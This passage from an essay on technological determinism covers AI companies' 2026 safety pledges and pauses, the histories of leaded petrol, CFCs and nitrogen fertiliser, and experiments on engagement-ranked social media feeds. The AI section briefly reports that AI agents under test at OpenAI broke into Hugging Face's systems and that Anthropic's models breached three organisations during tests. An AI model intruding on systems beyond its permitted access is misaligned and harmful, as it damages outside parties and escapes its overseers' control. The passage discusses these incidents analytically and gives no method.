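Constructionists also object to determinism on political grounds. Dotson (2015) treats it as an undemocratic belief because it makes people regard particular technologies as obligatory or unavoidable. People who see a technology as unavoidable are unlikely to try to stop it. Dotson extends the criticism to "permissionless innovation", the doctrine that developers should be free to introduce new technologies without asking for approval.

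This objection identifies a harm in exaggerating determinism, though it doesn't show that determinism is false. Each of the ten firms does best by adopting the process, whatever it believes the others will do. But people who expect every firm to adopt it are much less likely to propose an agreement. Calling the trap inevitable therefore makes escape less likely, even though five firms could escape it together.

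### AI companies' pledges and pauses in 2026

A recent test of both sides' arguments came in February 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the ten-firm example predicts, since Anthropic made its restraint depend on its rivals' position.

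The summer's events fit that prediction less well. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. The company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models again, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

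So the companies could stop, at least briefly, despite competition and without waiting for a general agreement. A constructionist could add that people inside and outside the companies evidently influenced what happened.

The pauses are still compatible with the competitive account. In the example, a firm stops on its own if it would bear more than 4 of the damage. A company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect investigations, lawsuits and frightened customers, so it bears much of the damage. We can therefore infer little from these incidents about how the companies would treat a harm spread thinly over the whole public. The completed pauses were also short or partial, and a company that delays for a few weeks loses only a small part of what it hopes to gain.

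The industry did not stop either. OpenAI began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, according to its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Reuters reported the launch of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same month as OpenAI's second pause. This is what we would expect from Critch's account, although it would take a much longer pause by a leading company to show whether its rivals took its place.

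In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies to do so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, the news agency ANI reported. Neither company made a similar commitment to slow down alone. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

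On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. Each of the ten firms would keep a promise not to use the process only if breaking it cost the firm more than the 3 it would gain.

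## Three cases of harm to health and ecosystems

The American chemist Thomas Midgley helped develop two products that governments later had to ban. In 1921, at General Motors, he found that a lead compound in petrol stopped engines from knocking. In 1928 he and his colleagues found a safe gas for refrigerators, one of the chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Both products worked well. Governments agreed to limit CFCs 13 years after the first warning, but the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars did not stop until 2021, 96 years after a scientist publicly warned about it. Nitrogen fertiliser also does serious damage, but billions of people depend on it for food, so the world cannot simply stop using it.

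### Leaded petrol

Engine knock occurs when fuel in a cylinder ignites at the wrong moment, which wastes power and can damage the engine. Adding a little tetraethyl lead to fuel prevents knock, so manufacturers could build engines that got more work out of each litre of fuel. The goal of better engines did not include controlling where the lead went afterwards. Lead is an element, so burning doesn't destroy it. It left the exhaust as fine dust that people breathed in or swallowed.

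The danger to the people who made the additive was soon obvious. In the 1920s, workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, fell ill with lead poisoning; 80% of them had convulsions and five died (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022, *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*). The producers paused briefly and then resumed.

The danger to everyone else was harder to see, but the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson foresaw it. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes an April 1925 speech in which he said the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. The US government held a hearing the next month. A committee of experts then reported no good grounds for a ban but asked for more research. For the next four decades, most of that research came from a laboratory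 funded by the industry. Its director, Robert Kehoe, held that the body naturally contains some lead and can cope with small amounts.

This view was still common in February 1972, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first proposed limiting lead in petrol on health grounds. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* recounts that the official who wrote the proposal had trouble finding scientists who would support it in public. The agency argued that the law let it act without irrefutable evidence of harm.

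The removal of lead from gasoline began in 1975 because doctors had found widespread lead poisoning in children and because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet limits on other pollutants. Hollingsworth and Rudik (2019), in *The social cost of leaded gasoline*, regard the converters as the main reason for the reduction. If so, much of the reduction happened because lead interfered with another technology.

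Producers resisted elsewhere too. In the 1990s Octel, the world's main manufacturer of the additive, ran newspaper advertisements in New Zealand under the heading "Unleaded petrol and cancer". Octel argued that high-octane unleaded petrol would put more benzene into exhaust gases. Benzene does cause cancer, and Angrand and colleagues also warn against using it to replace lead. But *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* points out that leaded petrol also contained likely carcinogens, which the industry didn't mention. The minister responsible wavered over the phase-out in late 1994.

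Many poorer countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, when the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and its partners began a campaign against it. The campaign ended 19 years later, when service stations in Algeria stopped selling the fuel (UNEP, *Era of leaded petrol over*, 2021). Small piston-engine aircraft and some racing cars still use it.

Leaded petrol prevented engine knock, but refiners could also do this by processing petrol differently or by adding alcohol, which General Motors had considered in the early 1920s. Lead was cheaper, and the company could patent its use.

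### What the lead did to children and adults

The evidence that petrol put lead into people's blood is strong. In the late 1970s nearly 80% of American children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms of lead in each decilitre of blood. By the early 1990s fewer than 5% did. Governments were also removing lead from paint and plumbing over those years, but the decline closely followed the amount of lead in petrol. Angrand and colleagues found that blood lead fell as countries removed lead from petrol, though some places did not follow this pattern. In Christchurch, New Zealand, blood lead fell between 1978 and 1984 while the lead content of petrol stayed the same. In Mumbai refiners halved the concentration of lead in petrol and blood lead hardly changed, probably because people were burning twice as much petrol.

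How much harm leaded petrol did is less certain, because people also take in lead from paint, pipes, mines, pottery and battery recycling. Researchers can isolate the effect of petrol only where exposure to lead from petrol changed and exposure from other sources did not.

Sweden phased out leaded petrol between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, and children's exposure fell further in some places than in others. Nilsson (2009), in *The Long-term Effects of Early Childhood Lead Exposure*, compared children across nine birth years and found that those whose exposure fell did better at school, in tests of cognitive ability and later at work. Grönqvist, Nilsson and Robling (2020), in *Understanding How Low Levels of Early Lead Exposure Affect Children's Life Trajectories*, followed 800,000 children into adulthood. They found that even low exposure affected the children's later lives, and that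 it harmed boys more than girls. Part of the effect on crime and education came through traits other than intelligence.

NASCAR and ARCA, two large American motor racing organisations, switched to unleaded fuel in 2007 and went on racing at the same tracks. Hollingsworth and Rudik compared counties with a racetrack to counties further away, before and after the switch. In the leaded years, high blood lead was 17% more common among tested children in the racing counties. After the switch, deaths among people over 65 fell by 1.7% there, relative to the distant counties, and deaths from ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply, fell by 4%. Deaths from diabetes, which the fuel should not have affected, didn't change. Neighbouring counties had smaller drops, as one would expect if the lead was responsible, although 1.7% seems a lot for a few races a year.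 Ohio State (2025) reports that a later study of the same switch linked the leaded fuel to lower achievement in elementary schools.

The largest figures cover lead from all sources. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by 2.6 points on average, or 824 million points in total. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, 5.9 points on average. They converted blood lead into IQ using an earlier analysis of children in several countries. No national blood survey existed before 1976, so they estimated earlier exposure from petrol sales. They consider petrol the dominant source from the 1940s to the late 1980s, so it probably accounts for much of the loss, but they do not give its share.

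*Development in Progress*, an essay by the Consilience Project, blurs this distinction. It says humanity lost nearly a billion IQ points to "this single innovation". The estimate by McFarland and colleagues is about that size, but it covers one country and every source of lead. The essay also cites 5.5 million deaths from heart disease in 2019, when almost no country sold leaded petrol for cars. Some of the lead in older people's bones and in city soil came from exhausts, but nobody can attribute all of those deaths to Midgley's additive.

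The 5.5 million figure, from a study by Bjørn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana, is also in dispute. The Global Burden of Disease project, which compares causes of death worldwide, put cardiovascular deaths from lead in the same year at 0.85 million (range 0.52 to 1.21 million), according to *Chronic lead exposure and burden of cardiovascular disease during 1990–2019*. That estimate counted only the deaths that lead causes by raising blood pressure. *Global burden of cardiovascular disease attributable to lead exposure* notes that the project's later figures are substantially higher.

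The Center for Global Development's *Does Lead Exposure Really Kill Five Million People Per Year?* tests the larger figure against the racing study. It converts the rise in children's blood lead near racetracks into an average of about 0.1 micrograms per decilitre. That went with 37 extra cardiovascular deaths per 100,000 older people, against a usual 1,845. The average in poorer countries is about 5 micrograms, or fifty times as much, which would mean

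50 × 37 = 1,850

extra deaths and so roughly double the risk. The figure of 5.5 million requires an increase of only about half. This is some support, but the calculation stretches a very small change fifty-fold and assumes that the damage rises in a straight line. The Center for Global Development found only two studies of adult deaths that could separate cause from correlation, and would like more. The harm to children's minds therefore rests on better evidence than the number of adult deaths does.

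### CFCs and the ozone layer

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride. These gases are poisonous, some are flammable, and leaks killed people in their homes. Midgley's team wanted a gas that was neither poisonous nor flammable. CFCs hardly react with anything, so they don't catch fire and aren't poisonous at ordinary concentrations. Midgley demonstrated this in 1930 by inhaling some and using it to blow out a candle. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids as well.

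The benefit was considerable, since a safe refrigerator protects a family from gas leaks and spoiled food. But the goal did not cover what would happen to the gas after it escaped. Most pollutants dissolve in rain or react in the lower air within days or years, but CFCs do neither. The two most common kinds last roughly 50 and 100 years, long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to break the molecules apart and release chlorine.

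Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages eyes and crops. Chlorine destroys it in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and then loses it to a free oxygen atom, which leaves the chlorine able to destroy more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound. The stability of CFCs was a good sign that they were safe in a kitchen, but it also allowed them to carry chlorine to the ozone layer.

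Nobody seems to have suspected this for more than forty years. James Lovelock, who measured CFCs across the Atlantic in the early 1970s, wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked where the gas would end up, and predicted that it would gradually thin the ozone layer. Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, and the US banned most of them in 1978. The industry called the theory unproven, and worldwide use soon grew again because of refrigeration, foam and solvents.

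The damage came faster than the theory predicted, and in a different place. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley had dropped by roughly 40% in about a decade. Researchers later traced the loss to thin clouds that form in the stratosphere during the polar winter. Reactions on the surfaces of these clouds turn harmless chlorine compounds into reactive ones, and when the sun returns in spring, the ozone disappears within weeks.

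Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the hole. It required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Amendments soon turned this into a full phase-out, by 1996 for richer countries and 2010 for the rest.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the old CFCs are still in the air. According to the 2022 scientific assessment for the Protocol, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if countries keep to present policies. Many of the first replacements, called HFCs, do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments extended the Protocol to cut HFCs too.

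Most of the harm CFCs could have done never happened. Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065, the simulated world had lost about two thirds of its ozone, and the summer sun at middle latitudes could burn skin in minutes. This is still some way from making human life impossible, since people could cover up or stay indoors, though crops could not. But it shows that a product that passed every sensible test at ground level could damage something life depends on everywhere, including for people who never used the product.

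### Nitrogen fertiliser

Plants need nitrogen to make protein. Air is mostly nitrogen, but its atoms come in pairs that hold together so tightly that plants cannot use them. Certain bacteria can separate them slowly, and farmers used to rely on these bacteria, on manure and on imported bird droppings. In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber found a way to combine nitrogen from the air with hydrogen:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

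The reaction that produces ammonia needs high pressure, heat and a catalyst, and Carl Bosch had made it work on an industrial scale by 1913. Most of the hydrogen it uses now comes from natural gas.

The Consilience Project reports that almost two-fifths of the people now alive, more than three billion, would not exist without the Haber-Bosch process. It also cites an estimate that nearly half the nitrogen in human bodies came from ammonia factories. The share of people who depend on synthetic fertiliser has to be estimated, because no one can observe today's world without it. That share would be smaller if people ate less meat and wasted less food, but no plausible change of diet would bring it close to zero.

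Farmers add nitrogen to their fields to raise yields, but that goal leaves out the nitrogen that the crop doesn't absorb. Worldwide, less than half of the nitrogen they add ends up in the harvest, and the rest does damage in several ways.

Some of the nitrogen becomes nitrate, which dissolves easily, and rain washes it into rivers and then the sea. There it feeds algae. When the algae die they sink, and the bacteria that decompose them use up the oxygen near the seabed. In summer a layer of warm, fresh water floats on top and stops new oxygen from mixing down. Some fish swim away, but worms, clams and other slow animals suffocate. One of the largest of these dead zones forms every summer in the Gulf of Mexico, where the Mississippi brings down nitrogen from the farms of the Midwest.

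Soil microbes turn some of the nitrogen into nitrous oxide, which over a century warms the climate about 270 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Ammonia also escapes from fields and combines in the air with gases from vehicles and power stations to form fine particles that damage people's lungs and hearts.

The Consilience Project lists many more side effects, including obesity, city life, genetically modified crops and the clearing of the Amazon for cattle. It admits that some are more loosely connected to fertiliser than others. Several of the connections depend on fertiliser having allowed more people to live. By that reasoning, fertiliser would be responsible for almost any harm that three billion people do, and for everything good they do. The nitrogen's path is a better basis for judging fertiliser, because an investigator can measure the nitrogen at each step.

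In the 1980s a huge dead zone formed regularly in the north-west of the Black Sea. After 1990, with the collapse of the Soviet Union, farmers in the region lost their subsidies and could afford far less fertiliser. Within a few years the dead zone had almost vanished. This accidental test is good evidence that fertiliser caused the dead zone, but because the farms were failing, it is a poor model for a remedy.

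In 2021, Sri Lanka's government suddenly banned imports of synthetic fertiliser, partly to save foreign currency. Rice harvests dropped sharply, and the government lifted most of the ban within the year.

Partial correction works better because the last few kilograms of fertiliser on a rich field add little to the yield and mostly wash away, whereas the first few on a poor field raise it a great deal. From the 1980s, Denmark limited how much nitrogen farmers could apply and required them to store and use manure properly. Over about three decades, it roughly halved the surplus nitrogen on its farms without losing production, though its coastal waters still run short of oxygen in many summers.

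### Pollution, wrongdoing and emergent harm

Leaded petrol was ordinary pollution on a very large scale, and it would have done its damage even if every part had worked as specified. The harm was not emergent in the strict sense, however, because the lead, like other exhaust fumes, mostly added up.

Leaded petrol was also partly a case of wrongdoing. The producers knew by 1925 that the additive had killed workers and that a respected scientist expected it to poison the public. Hollingsworth and Rudik observe that industry often treated uncertainty about lead and similar hazards as evidence that they were harmless. Leaded petrol is much better evidence that a harm can last for decades after someone predicts it than it is for the premise about faultless systems, because a firm that sells a product under these conditions is at least negligent.

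The makers of CFCs were more innocent, at least until 1974, because they had no good reason to suspect the gas was harmful. The damage was also partly a sum, since more CFCs meant more chlorine, but it was emergent too, in a fairly mild way. The main reaction in the Antarctic ozone hole needs two molecules of chlorine monoxide to meet, and if there are twice as many, they meet about four times as often. One company's gas therefore did more damage in air that already contained everyone else's, and a small CFC industry might never have produced a hole.

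Fertiliser is the clearest example. Ammonia from fertiliser combines with exhaust gases to form particles that neither would produce alone. A farmer and a driver can each obey the law, use sound equipment and intend no harm, yet together pollute the air of a town neither has visited. Nitrous oxide from fertiliser, by contrast, accumulates without needing a second pollutant. Dead zones are an intermediate case, because no single farm could cause one, but each contributes in much the same way.

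### Why correction took such different times

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Nitrogen fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1925 | 1974 | Dead zone in the Gulf of Mexico mapped since 1985 |
| Correction | Removal from 1975 in the US, complete worldwide in 2021 | Treaty in 1987, phase-out by 1996 and 2010 | Partial, in some countries |
| Substitute | Available from the start | Developed within a few years | None on the scale needed |
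| Who had to change | Oil refiners and carmakers | A small number of chemical companies and their customers | Hundreds of millions of farms |

Substitutes explain part of the difference. Other gases could replace CFCs in spray cans straight away. By 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, expected to be able to sell new refrigerants if regulation created a market for them, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. The makers of tetraethyl lead had no similar prospect of profiting from a replacement, because refiners could prevent knock without buying an additive from them.

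But good substitutes are not enough to end a harmful technology quickly, since leaded petrol had them all along. Competition between countries doesn't explain that delay either. Lead dust falls mainly near the roads where the petrol is burned, so a country that removes lead from its petrol gets most of the benefit itself, even if its neighbours haven't acted.

A better explanation is that the harm was almost invisible. No parent or doctor can tell that a child has lost three IQ points. Only a comparison of many children could reveal the loss, and for decades the industry paid for most of the relevant research. Henderson's prediction was right about this. By the time independent evidence became strong, refineries and older engines had been built around lead, and poorer countries had other uses for the money needed to convert them.

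The ozone hole was easy for the public to understand, and scientists could measure it without asking the manufacturers for data. Monitoring also made the ban hard to evade. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 the emissions had fallen again.

Countries cooperated on CFCs, which should have been the hardest case because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere and every country would gain by letting others pay. One reason was that the benefits of cutting CFCs were unusually large relative to the cost. An EPA analysis from the time estimated that even if the US cut CFCs alone, it would gain more than a trillion dollars, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, at a cost of about $21 billion. Unlike each of the ten firms on the river, the US would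 bear more of the damage from its own pollution than it earned from polluting, so it wasn't in a trap. For countries that did not expect to gain by cutting alone, the Protocol changed the incentives. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid for poorer ones to convert.

Fertiliser has none of these advantages. A farmer in Iowa who uses less may lose part of his crop, while the fishermen who benefit live a thousand miles away in Louisiana. Inspectors can visit a few chemical plants, but they cannot monitor the runoff from every field. In 2001 US federal and state officials set a goal of shrinking the Gulf dead zone to less than 5,000 square kilometres by 2015. They later moved the date to 2035, and in the early 2020s the average area was still about twice the target. Researchers measure the zone every summer and publish the result, so concealment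 does little to explain the missed target.

The same difference appears within the ozone problem. The chemist Paul Crutzen had worked out by 1970 that nitrous oxide also destroys ozone. Now that CFC emissions have fallen, it does more damage to the ozone layer than any other gas people still emit, but the Montreal Protocol doesn't limit it. Most of it comes from farming, and governments have no replacement to offer farmers.

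## Harm to wellbeing from feeds ranked for engagement

Loneliness and anger can't be measured with a blood test, as lead exposure can. But researchers can change a social media feed for some users at random and compare them with users whose feed was left alone, which nobody could do with leaded petrol or CFCs.

### How a feed is ranked

Most users follow more accounts than they can keep up with, so a platform has to choose which posts they see first. The simplest method is a reverse-chronological feed, with the newest posts at the top. Large platforms usually rank posts by how they predict each user will respond. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) notes that Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including reposts, replies and lingering on a post for at least two minutes.

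The platform gives each prediction a weight and adds them up:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

Each *p* is the predicted chance of one kind of response, or the predicted viewing time, and each *w* is how much the company values it. The feed shows the highest-scoring posts first.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1, while a long look and a reply, whether furious or delighted, have weights of 10 each. A friend's holiday photograph has a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a reply and 1% of a long look, so it scores 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3. An insulting political post has a 4% chance of a like, 5% of a reply and 3% of a long look, so it scores 0.04 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.84. The feed shows the political post first, although the user is less likely to like it.

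Feeds ranked for engagement are an unusually clear case of a narrow goal. Engineers have written the proxy, engagement, into software that optimizes for it every time someone opens the app, so nobody has to infer it from a society's behaviour. The app competes with sleep, work and friends for the user's limited time, and the company pays nothing for the hours it takes. However, a user who feels worse can leave, and platforms test whether changes to the ranking bring people back. For this reason, Milli and colleagues expected Twitter's ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry than a chronological feed would.

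People who say that ranking harms wellbeing may mean that it promotes posts users don't want, that it makes users unhappier, or that it damages a society. These claims need different evidence, because someone can dislike a post without becoming unhappier, and a feed that everyone enjoys could still be bad for elections.

### Whether ranking promotes what users do not want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, and the ten newest posts from accounts that user followed. The participants then rated all the posts in random order.

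The researchers give the differences in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings vary. A difference of 0.5 would move a post from the 50th percentile to about the 69th, and one of 0.06 would move it to about the 52nd.

Posts from the ranked feed expressed more anger than those from the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Among political posts alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Users said they wanted to see the ranked feed's posts slightly more than the chronological feed's (by 0.06), but they liked its political posts less (by 0.18).

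So the common complaint that ranked feeds show people what they don't want was true of Twitter's political posts, but not of Twitter as a whole. In Twitter's own tests, people had spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. A manager who looked only at those results would have had no reason to suspect that users valued the political posts less.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the same posts by what each user said they wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped posts from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. Users' stated preferences are therefore also a proxy, and perhaps not a very good one for what a democracy needs.

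The study is limited to one platform and one month, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also rated every post, whereas people normally scroll past most of them. But each person judged both feeds, so differences between people cannot explain the result, and the results were similar when an AI model rated the content of the same posts.

### Whether it makes users unhappier

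The ranked feed had mixed effects on how people felt. After reading its posts, they reported more anger (0.27 standard deviations), anxiety (0.12) and sadness (0.09), but also more happiness (0.12).

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, tested how long such feelings last with a ten-day experiment on X (formerly Twitter). It ran in the summer before the 2024 US election, and 1,256 people completed it. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and a post with at least four counted as hostile. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved hostile posts down the feeds of one group and added more to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group.

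While they were scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and their sadness about 4 points lower. Those who saw more hostile posts rated both higher by similar amounts. But when the researchers asked afterwards about the whole week, they found no significant difference in emotions, so the effect was probably brief.

Researchers have looked for more lasting changes by paying people to leave a platform. These experiments don't isolate the effect of ranking, because someone who leaves Facebook also gives up its messages from relatives, its groups and its advertisements. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports the first large experiment of this kind, in which people left Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm election. Those who left saw more of their friends and family,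 watched more television alone and knew less about the news. Their wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. After the experiment they used Facebook less and put a lower value on it, which suggests that some of them had overestimated how much it benefited them.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger experiment of the same kind, run before the 2020 US presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. The rest received $25 to deactivate for the first week only, so the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks. Participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks.

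| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Leaving Instagram | 0.041 |
| Leaving Facebook | 0.060 |
| Average psychological intervention in a 2021 review | 0.27 |
| Decline in young people's emotional state, 2008–2022 (different index) | 0.37 |
| Gap between Republicans and Democrats in the sample | 0.48 |

The improvements are small, and the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. But an average gain of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone improved slightly, or that 6 people in 100 improved by a full standard deviation and the rest didn't change. The researchers found signs that the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, but they had not planned these comparisons in advance.

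The phone data help explain why the effects were small. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. Many participants may have swapped one ranked feed for another, in which case the experiment is weak evidence about life without such feeds. The participants were also all adults who were willing to leave for the money. Meta took part in the study, and several of its employees are co-authors, but the outside academics controlled the analysis and the company could not block publication.

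### Whether it harms a society

Most experiments on this question measure affective polarisation, meaning dislike of people who support the other party. Piccardi and colleagues asked participants to rate their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts for a week felt 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that Americans' feelings had taken about three years to cool by that much.

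That is a large effect for one week, but the true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, and nobody knows how long it lasted. The experiment also tested the effect of hostile posts, not of engagement ranking. Political posts received more engagement than other posts, but hostile posts received no more than moderate political ones. Ranking for engagement may therefore promote hostile posts mainly because it promotes political posts in general.

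The researchers found no measurable loss of engagement when they ranked hostile posts lower. If that holds on a larger scale, a platform could make its feed less hostile without losing much to its rivals. But a loss too small for an experiment of this size to detect could still matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

Andrew Guess and colleagues ran a much larger experiment for *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). They gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarisation did not change significantly. Critics later pointed out that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the ranked feed used for comparison may have contained less misinformation than usual.

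The two results are compatible because a chronological feed changes many things at once, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed only the hostile posts. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil posts but increased political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources, and these effects may have partly cancelled out. The first Facebook experiment also had mixed effects, since the people who left became less polarised but also less informed.

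The evidence is therefore strongest for the claim about unwanted political posts, at least on Twitter. There is reasonably good evidence that Facebook has a small effect on adult happiness, though ranking may not be the cause. The evidence for harm to a society is thin and mixed.

### The dispute over adolescents

None of these experiments included children. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. Part of his evidence is that the rise began in several countries soon after teenagers got smartphones and was steeper among girls, who use social media more than boys do.

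Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge put the correlation between social media use and poor mental health among girls at around 0.2. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski had reported a much weaker link in 2019. In surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents, digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. They noted that the link between eating potatoes and wellbeing was almost as negative.

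To compare these figures, suppose we split a group of girls into a heavier-using half and a lighter-using half. With a correlation of 0.2, about 56% of the heavier users would be in the unhappier half, against 44% of the lighter users. With a correlation of 0.06, the figures would be about 52% and 48%. Much of the disagreement comes from what each side chose to measure. Orben and Przybylski included television and games, and boys as well as girls, which could make a link between social media and girls' unhappiness look weaker.

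Neither figure shows what causes what. The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in a 2024 review of Haidt's book that young people who already have problems may use social media more, or use it differently. A bad home life could also make a teenager both unhappy and likely to spend more time on her phone. Orben and colleagues found evidence in 2022 that social media use and life satisfaction affect each other. Heavier use predicted slightly lower life satisfaction a year later at certain ages, such as 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys, but lower life satisfaction also predicted heavier use.

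Allcott and colleagues compared estimates from the usual correlational methods with the results of their own experiment. The correlational estimates were wrong, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. A weak correlation could therefore hide a real harm, and a strong one could exaggerate it.

The timing argument has a similar weakness. Many other things changed after 2010, including how readily teenagers reported distress and how often doctors asked about it. In a large 2023 review, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. Haidt may still be right that social media seriously harms some teenagers, even if he is wrong that it explains most of the rise.

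### Courts and regulators in 2026

While researchers were still debating the evidence, American juries had to decide whether platforms had harmed individual teenagers. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury heard the case of Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who blamed the platforms she had used as a child for her anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. Duffy (2026) reports in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* that the jury found both companies negligent and decided that they had known their designs were dangerous, failed to warn users and caused her substantial harm. The companies had questioned whether social media addiction exists and blamed alleged abuse by her parents, according to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026). The jury awarded her $6 million. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in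 July.

The second Los Angeles trial ended without a verdict. Meta settled with both teenage plaintiffs, and Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, as Law360 reported in *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

The largest agreement came in August, when Meta settled with the attorneys general of nearly every US state. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. The company agreed to limit users under 18 to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, unless a parent changes the limit, and to block most of both platforms for them between midnight and 6 a.m. It will also hide like counts from these users and offer them a feed that isn't personalised. Only 1.1% of teenage users had the existing voluntary daily limit, according to an internal document cited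 in The Indian Express' *Meta agrees to $17bn child safety settlement*.

In February 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations broke EU law. It said the company had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of compulsive use.

The verdict is limited evidence in the scientific dispute, because the jurors decided what probably happened to one person, and a design could badly harm her while barely affecting the average user. A settlement is even weaker evidence, because a company may pay to avoid a trial it expects to win.

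If the jury was right that the companies knew of the danger, the case is also poor evidence for the premise about faultless systems. Like the tobacco companies, they may have wanted the addiction but not the illness, since they would have earned just as much from a girl who was addicted but happy.

The settlement also shows the pressure of competition. Meta (2026) said that the new protections would be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too. According to Scientific American, about $5.3 billion of the roughly $18 billion that Meta may pay depends on whether they do, and the daily limit would fall to one hour if they did. Meta has an obvious interest in its rivals facing the same restrictions, but teenagers could respond to a limit on Instagram by opening TikTok, as most adults in the deactivation experiment moved to other apps.

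### Effects that appear only when everyone takes part

Experiments on scattered individuals may miss harm that arises because everyone else is on the platform too. A simple model shows how. Suppose a teenager's wellbeing is

*W* = *W*₀ − *a* × *u* − *b* × *s*,

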